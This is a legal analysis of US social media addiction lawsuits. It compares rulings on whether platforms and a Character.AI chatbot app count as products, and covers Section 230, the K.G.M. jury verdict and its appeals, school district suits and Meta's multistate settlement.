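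What counts as the product is also somewhat unclear. If a medicine bottle has no childproof lock, the bottle is the product and the missing lock is the defect. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the defects themselves "are classified as products," and elsewhere called them product components. She did not say what they were components of, if not the platform, which she had declined to classify.

Gonzalez Rogers held that the absence of default time limits could support a product claim, but she wrote elsewhere in the same order that Section 230 bars that claim. If it does, the product ruling makes no difference. She did not resolve this in autumn 2024, when she ruled on the school districts' complaint in a similarly titled *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*. That order lists her earlier findings, and missing default limits appear both among the allegations that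 may proceed and among those that Section 230 bars.

### What the companies owe their users

Once Gonzalez Rogers had classified some features as products, she readily found that the companies owed a duty to users, because both sides accepted that a manufacturer must design its products with reasonable care and warn of their dangers. In the negligent design claims, the duty covers only those features. Having children as users does not make the duty stricter, but a company must take account of how children behave.

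The judge refused to extend the duty to protecting children from adult predators. A business generally has no duty to stop one person from harming another unless it has a special relationship with either of them or its own conduct created or increased the risk. The plaintiffs conceded that there was no special relationship. They alleged that the companies pushed children to use the apps more while knowing, or having reason to know, that predators also used the apps. The judge found this allegation too general.

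She compared it with *Ileto v. Glock* (2003), in which shooting victims alleged that gun manufacturers had deliberately produced more guns than the legal market could absorb, and so supplied an illegal market that served people barred from owning guns. This allegation tied the companies' own actions to dangerous buyers. Gonzalez Rogers let the social media plaintiffs amend their complaint and suggested that evidence from the companies might help them make a similar connection.

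### Why Judge Kuhl said no

Kuhl considered each platform as a whole. She agreed that the platforms are not tangible, then asked whether they resemble goods, given the purpose of product liability. Courts created it to help people injured by mass-produced goods. These people often had no contract with the manufacturer, which could defeat their claims, and they might be unable to show that anyone had been careless. A teenager on Instagram, by contrast, deals directly with Meta. Kuhl also described the alleged problems as "features" and not "bugs," because the plaintiffs claimed that the companies had deliberately built the platforms to keep children using them.

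She also thought that the usual tests for a defective design would not work. California juries ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Jurors can apply either test to a lawnmower because everyone knows what it is for. But people use social media sites for different purposes. A grandmother may want only to see pictures of her grandchildren, while a business wants customers and a teenager wants comments on her photos. The algorithms also adapt to each user, so people do not all receive the same thing.

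The plaintiffs cited a 1985 California case in which an appeals court let a woman sue her electric utility under strict liability after a 7,000-volt surge injured her at home. The court reasoned partly that she should not have to prove negligence and that the utility could spread the cost among its customers. Kuhl replied that if such policy goals were enough, virtually every injury claim would become a product claim, and that product liability did not fit the case before her.

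She therefore dismissed the design claims in both strict liability and negligence. She also dismissed the failure-to-warn claims, because the plaintiffs had based them on product liability. She did not decide whether they could bring a negligent failure-to-warn claim without a product.

The general negligence claim survived because it concerns what the companies did. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. Kuhl relied on *Hacala v. Bird Rides* (2023), in which a pedestrian tripped over a rental scooter. A California appeals court held that the scooter company had owed her a duty of care. In Kuhl's view, the social media companies similarly owe a duty to their users.

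California courts make exceptions to this duty only when foreseeability and public policy justify them. Kuhl found no reason to make one. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies' own research had warned them of the harm, and the companies had not argued that they were free of moral blame or that insurance would be hard to obtain.

### What a plaintiff would have to prove

Suppose a 13-year-old girl uses an app until two every morning and develops insomnia and depression. The app doesn't let users limit the length of a session, and her lawyers argue that an optional timer would have helped her stop.

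| | Strict liability for design | Negligent design | General negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a product be involved? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What was wrong? | The design was unreasonably dangerous without a timer | The company took too little care in designing the product | The company took too little care in designing or running the app |
| Must she show carelessness? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must she show that the lack of a timer harmed her? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

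Under strict liability, a plaintiff could win by showing that a timer was cheap and practical and that the design was too dangerous without one. In a negligence case, she would also have to show that the company should have foreseen the harm and acted differently, so its internal research on teenagers' sleep could be crucial.

If she sued for failure to warn, she would not need to show that the app should have had a timer.

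Under the 2023 rulings, a user who claims she was harmed because a platform lacked a timer to limit her use could pursue design claims for both strict liability and negligence in the federal proceeding, but only a general negligence claim in the state one. In either court, the company could argue that she would have ignored a timer.

### Should product law cover platforms?

The main argument for extending product law to social media features is that the company controls the design and profits from it, while a child can neither inspect nor change it. Strict liability would give the company a reason to look for dangers it might otherwise miss, and families would not have to prove what its employees knew. Courts have applied product law to electricity, so they can apply it to something intangible when those reasons are strong enough.

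Kuhl answers that negligence already covers the wrong these plaintiffs describe. If a company knowingly addicted children, the plaintiffs do not need strict liability, which was designed for cases in which nobody can prove fault. The companies added that if all software counted as a product, product liability law would reach programs that provide services or mainly convey ideas. The Los Angeles verdict partly supports Kuhl, since the plaintiff won on negligence. Strict liability would still matter, though, to a family that could prove a design was dangerous but not that the company was careless.

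Kuhl's point about personalization is persuasive for a recommendation feed, which differs for each user, but much weaker for a deletion process that sends every user through the same seven buttons. Section 230 had already removed the feed from the federal design claims, so Gonzalez Rogers mostly classified simpler features that work the same way for everyone. Kuhl never considered whether a parental control or a timer might be a product on its own. The two judges therefore disagree less about any one feature than their conclusions suggest.

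### Chatbots

A federal judge in Florida soon faced the same question about an AI chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, killed himself. He had exchanged messages with chatbots that play fictional characters on the app Character.AI, and she alleged that he had become obsessed with one. The company argued that the app was a service. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the product claims, holding that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

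Conway cited Gonzalez Rogers's ruling, but only as one side of a split among courts. She cited a California trial court, which had found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product," as the other side. She relied more on *Brookes*, which had applied Florida law to the Lyft app. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* has a broader title than Conway's ruling supports, since she did not hold that all software is a product.

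Some of the alleged defects, such as the failure to check users' ages and the lack of a way to report problems, resemble those in the social media cases. Others are harder to separate from content. The mother complained that the chatbots were programmed to imitate human mannerisms, which they do largely through the words they produce. Conway acknowledged that the conversations themselves may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged defects. This test is looser than asking whether a defect is independent of content. Under it, the family in the Netflix case could have argued that the recommendation system made the girl's exposure to the series possible.

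Treating an app as a product can also bring other companies into a case. Conway allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component manufacturer, because the mother alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model behind the chatbots and helped integrate it into the app.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman expected the *Garcia* decision to encourage more suits. He thought early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or that the suits might overwhelm the AI industry. The case settled in January 2026, before any jury had decided whether the app was defective.

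## The Los Angeles trial, the verdict and the appeals

The first addiction case to reach a jury came from the state proceeding. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M., said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. Her case was a bellwether, an early trial that helps both sides predict how thousands of similar cases may go.

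K.G.M. sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. She had to prove negligence because Kuhl had ruled that the platforms are not products. She also had to prove that the apps' design had harmed her, because Section 230 prevented her from relying only on the posts and videos she saw there.

### Which experts could testify

The plaintiff in a case like this needs experts on general causation, meaning whether social media can cause this kind of harm at all. The plaintiffs in the state proceeding offered 11 such experts, and the companies asked Kuhl to exclude them. On September 22, 2025, she allowed ten to testify (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*).

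In the same ruling, Kuhl set the rule that governed the trial. A company is not liable in negligence for allowing harmful content on its platform, but it can be liable for a feature if a jury finds that it designed or operated the platform negligently and that the design or operation was a "substantial factor" in the plaintiff's injury. In California, a substantial factor must contribute more than trivially to the harm but need not be the only cause.

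The companies argued that Section 230 barred the experts' testimony. *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (Mekelburg, 2025) reports that Kuhl called it "unsurprising" that many of the experts thought some content could harm minors. The experts could still testify, as long as the plaintiffs did not try to hold the companies liable for letting that content exist.

Kuhl also noted that many of the studies the experts relied on had found correlations between social media use and mental health problems regardless of what the minors were watching. She took this as a sign that the research was about the platforms and not just their content. But a study that does not separate the effects of content from those of design cannot show which one caused the harm. The correlations could also arise because unhappy teenagers use the apps more.

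The companies accused the experts of over-extrapolating from the data and cherry-picking results. They also said the platforms' features differ too much for researchers to group them together. Kuhl rejected the argument about features and said the companies could cross-examine the experts at trial. She let the experts discuss the companies' internal documents but not what the companies had intended. She excluded only one expert, a clinical psychologist in Denmark who had done no research and had not explained how she reached her opinions.

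### Why the case went to a jury

All four companies then asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a jury to resolve. Kuhl denied their requests on November 5, 2025 (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025). K.G.M.'s two remaining claims were negligence and negligent failure to warn.

Meta had also asked for separate rulings on 20 injuries, features and warnings. One of those rulings would have declared that Section 230 bars any claim of harm from recommended content. Kuhl replied that California procedure did not let a judge rule on part of a claim at this stage, just as it had not in 2023. Her July 2024 ruling on which features Section 230 protects still applied, but she would not add to it by ruling on K.G.M.'s case feature by feature.

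Meta's main argument was that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to watch content. Kuhl answered that a company can be liable for harm from the feature itself, even if the feature also pushed the user toward harmful content. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her, and Meta neither denied that she had said so nor objected to the testimony. Kuhl held that this was enough to create a factual dispute.

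This standard is easy to meet. Kuhl did not find that the testimony was true, and a user may not be able to tell whether the scrolling or the videos made her unhappy. Meta pointed out that K.G.M. had used Instagram rather than Facebook because she preferred its content. Kuhl thought K.G.M.'s reason for starting might matter, but that there was also evidence that Instagram's features had affected her continued use.

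Kuhl's order makes the distinction between design and content depend on what harmed a particular person. Gonzalez Rogers had treated the distinction as a question of law and asked what the company would have to change. Under Kuhl's approach, Meta could be liable to a girl who became addicted to scrolling its endless feed, but not to one who was harmed only by a video she found there.

Kuhl rejected the First Amendment defense for similar reasons. Snap cited the Ninth Circuit's decision to block California's rule on "like" counts. She replied that the plaintiffs blamed notifications that allegedly manipulated how long they stayed on the app, not the display of likes.

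### The dispute over causation

K.G.M. testified that YouTube's autoplay had contributed to her addiction and that TikTok's endless scrolling had interfered with her sleep. She also said that social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression and made her more insecure. An expert witness, Dr. Bagot, testified that features on these platforms can cause such harms.

ByteDance said K.G.M. had mental health problems before she used TikTok. Snap said her records documented many other causes and that she had no admissible expert evidence that Snapchat had injured her. Google called the causation issues "undeniably complex." The companies all argued that if anything online had harmed her, it was content.

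Kuhl left these questions to the jury. An app can make an existing problem worse, so K.G.M.'s earlier difficulties did not defeat her claim. But Kuhl's reasoning about Snap shows how little a plaintiff needs to reach trial. She reasoned that a jury could conclude Snapchat's features had harmed K.G.M. because K.G.M. had used the app and Bagot thought its features could cause such harms. The companies could fairly object that the same reasoning would apply to a teenager who used Snapchat but became depressed for some other reason.

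Bagot's list of harmful Snapchat features also included disappearing messages, but Kuhl had already held that Section 230 protects that feature. Expert evidence about the combined effect of several features is hard to apply when the law excludes one of them, because the jury has to estimate what the others would have done without it.

The failure-to-warn claim raised a different causation problem. The companies pointed out that K.G.M. had not read Instagram's terms of service, and that neither she nor her mother had read TikTok's, so a warning there would have changed nothing. The plaintiff's expert said that warnings should be large and prominent. K.G.M.'s mother testified that she first learned of the dangers from the television program *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter had started using the apps. She said she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier. A jury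 could believe her, though she was speaking in hindsight.

### The verdict

TikTok and Snap settled with K.G.M. for undisclosed sums before the trial began, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, which they argued could lead people to use the platforms for longer and less intentionally. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), defense lawyers repeatedly questioned whether the evidence and arguments strayed into content that Section 230 protects. YouTube also argued that it is a video service, not social media. Meta maintained that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app."

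On March 25, 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by both companies had been a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The $6 million award had two equal parts:

- **Compensatory damages** of $3 million, for the harm she suffered.
- **Punitive damages** of $3 million, to punish the companies. California allows these only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so carelessness alone would not have been enough.

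Under the substantial factor test, K.G.M. could win even if she had earlier problems and other troubles in her life, as long as the companies' negligence contributed significantly to her harm. The jury could therefore accept some of the companies' arguments about causation and still find for her. The verdict is also compatible with Meta's statement that no single app explains teenage mental health.

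### The appeals

Meta and Google asked Kuhl for a new trial and for judgment notwithstanding the verdict, in which a judge sets aside the jury's decision because the evidence could not legally support it. She denied both requests on June 9, 2026, a date inferred from MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7 and YouTube on July 13. The companies were to present their arguments in later filings, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Section 230 is a likely ground for appeal, since both companies raised it throughout the trial.

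It may also be their best one. Appeals courts usually defer to a jury on questions such as whether an app contributed to someone's depression, but they decide questions of law for themselves. Gonzalez Rogers had removed infinite scroll and autoplay, both central to K.G.M.'s case, from the federal design claims. If the California appeals court agrees with her, it will have to decide whether the verdict can stand without those features or whether K.G.M. needs a new trial. If it agrees with Kuhl, plaintiffs in the state proceeding can keep using infinite scroll as evidence of negligence.

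### Later cases in Los Angeles

Kuhl had planned nine individual bellwether trials in three batches. By early November 2026, only K.G.M.'s had ended in a verdict.

A Florida teenager withdrew his suit against Meta on July 22, 2026, five days before it was due to be the next to go to trial, according to Law360's *Teen Drops Meta Mental Health Suit Ahead Of Bellwether Trial*. In August, a lawyer for two other teenagers asked Kuhl to combine their trials. A lawyer for Meta objected that the two cases were "fundamentally different," as Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reported.

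The two cases were nevertheless due to go before a single jury. The plaintiffs were Kadence, an 18-year-old from Mississippi, and Shawna, a 16-year-old from Illinois. They blamed the apps for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled first. Meta settled on October 30, during jury selection, and Snap followed on November 2, which ended the trial before opening statements. The terms are confidential.

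In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), the child safety campaigner Sarah Gardner says Snap feared what its internal documents would reveal. That is plausible, but Gardner is a longtime critic of the company, and defendants also settle to avoid legal costs and the risk of a large award. Without the settlement amounts, outsiders cannot tell how strong the companies thought the two cases were.

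The settlements also kept a second jury from testing Kuhl's distinction between design and content. The appeals court will have only K.G.M.'s trial to examine, and the companies have avoided another public verdict while the appeal is pending.

### The school districts

School districts have fared very differently in the two proceedings. They say the apps harmed their students, and that the schools had to pay for counseling, discipline and extra supervision as a result.

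On June 7, 2024, Kuhl dismissed the claims of four school districts, in California, Florida, Rhode Island and Washington. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Opinion and Order re (1) Defendants' Demurrer to Certain School District Complaints* (2024), she relied mainly on the economic loss rule. Under this rule, people usually cannot recover money they lost through someone else's carelessness unless they also suffered an injury or property damage. California's Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 when it denied compensation to businesses that lost money after a gas leak drove nearby residents away.

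The rule is meant to limit liability. Kuhl saw no principled way to let the districts sue while excluding others. Private schools and colleges could make the same claim, and so could employers whose staff missed work because of an addiction that began in childhood. The effects might also last for years after the companies changed their apps. California makes an exception for special relationships, such as that between a notary who mishandles a will and the person who should have inherited. The districts did not claim such a relationship with the companies.

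She also refused to expand liability to make up for Section 230. She reasoned that Congress had chosen to limit what people can recover from online publishers, and that courts should not "fix" that choice by letting people sue over harm to somebody else.

Gonzalez Rogers had let most of the districts' claims in the federal proceeding go forward, so districts that Kuhl's ruling did not cover could keep suing there. In July 2026, *California school districts seek money, changes to social media apps in lawsuits* (Sanganeria, 2026) reported that Los Angeles Unified was among the California districts still suing there.

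The first federal bellwether was a suit by Breathitt County, a small rural school district in Kentucky. The district sought more than $60 million for mental health programs and lessons about the dangers of the digital world. Its superintendent estimated that he spent about 20% of his working time on social media concerns. A former high school principal said her two assistant principals had spent at least half of theirs.

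This testimony makes the district's loss more definite than the losses of Kuhl's hypothetical employers would be. It does not show how much of that time went to problems caused by the apps' design. The principal's examples included students who filmed fights and bullied one another online, and a company could attribute those problems to what the students posted.

A jury never considered the question. All four companies settled in May 2026, before a trial scheduled for June 12. Bloomberg's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026) obtained the terms through records that Kentucky law makes public:

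| Company | Payment to Breathitt County |
|---|---|
| Meta | $9 million |
| Snap | $8 million |
| TikTok | $8 million |
| YouTube | Slightly more than $2 million, plus teacher training |

The total of about $27 million is less than half what the Breathitt district asked for, but more than its annual budget of $25 million and more than four times what the jury awarded K.G.M. The companies had chosen Breathitt as the first case and described it as representative of rural districts with fewer than 2,000 students.

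The settlement covers only Breathitt. More than 1,300 other districts had filed similar suits, and if each received the same amount, the companies would owe over $35 billion. That is a rough estimate, since the districts differ in size and the strength of their evidence. The next trial, which the plaintiffs chose, involves a district in Tucson, Arizona, and is scheduled for February 2027.

### The states' case against Meta

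The first federal trial in the litigation opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try claims that Meta had violated their consumer protection laws. The trial also covered claims by all 29 states that Meta had illegally collected children's data, according to *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026). Eight jurors were to advise Gonzalez Rogers, who would make the final decision.

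The states' lawyer told the jurors that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to young users and put profits ahead of safety. Meta called its safety practices the best in the industry. A claim that a company misled the public depends less on what happened to any one child, so the states did not face the same problem of proof as K.G.M. They could also seek much larger penalties, and Kentucky alone wanted $40 billion.

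Meta settled on August 26, in the trial's second week. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to change Facebook and Instagram, and Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal with the 29 states the same day, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported. The agreement also ended a separate trial in Tennessee. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) put the maximum at $18 billion and the number of participating states at 48. Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms were too lenient.

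Meta's promises include daily time limits and a block on notifications during the school day, according to *3 things districts need to know* (Arundel, 2026). In 2023, Gonzalez Rogers held that families could not base design claims on the timing of notifications. A company can agree to such a change without a court deciding whether Section 230 or the First Amendment would allow a judge to order it.

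New Mexico sued Meta separately in state court, and on March 24, the day before the verdict for K.G.M., a jury imposed a $375 million penalty. In early August, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month (about three hours a day), and put warnings on its platforms. Meta has said it will appeal the jury's verdict.
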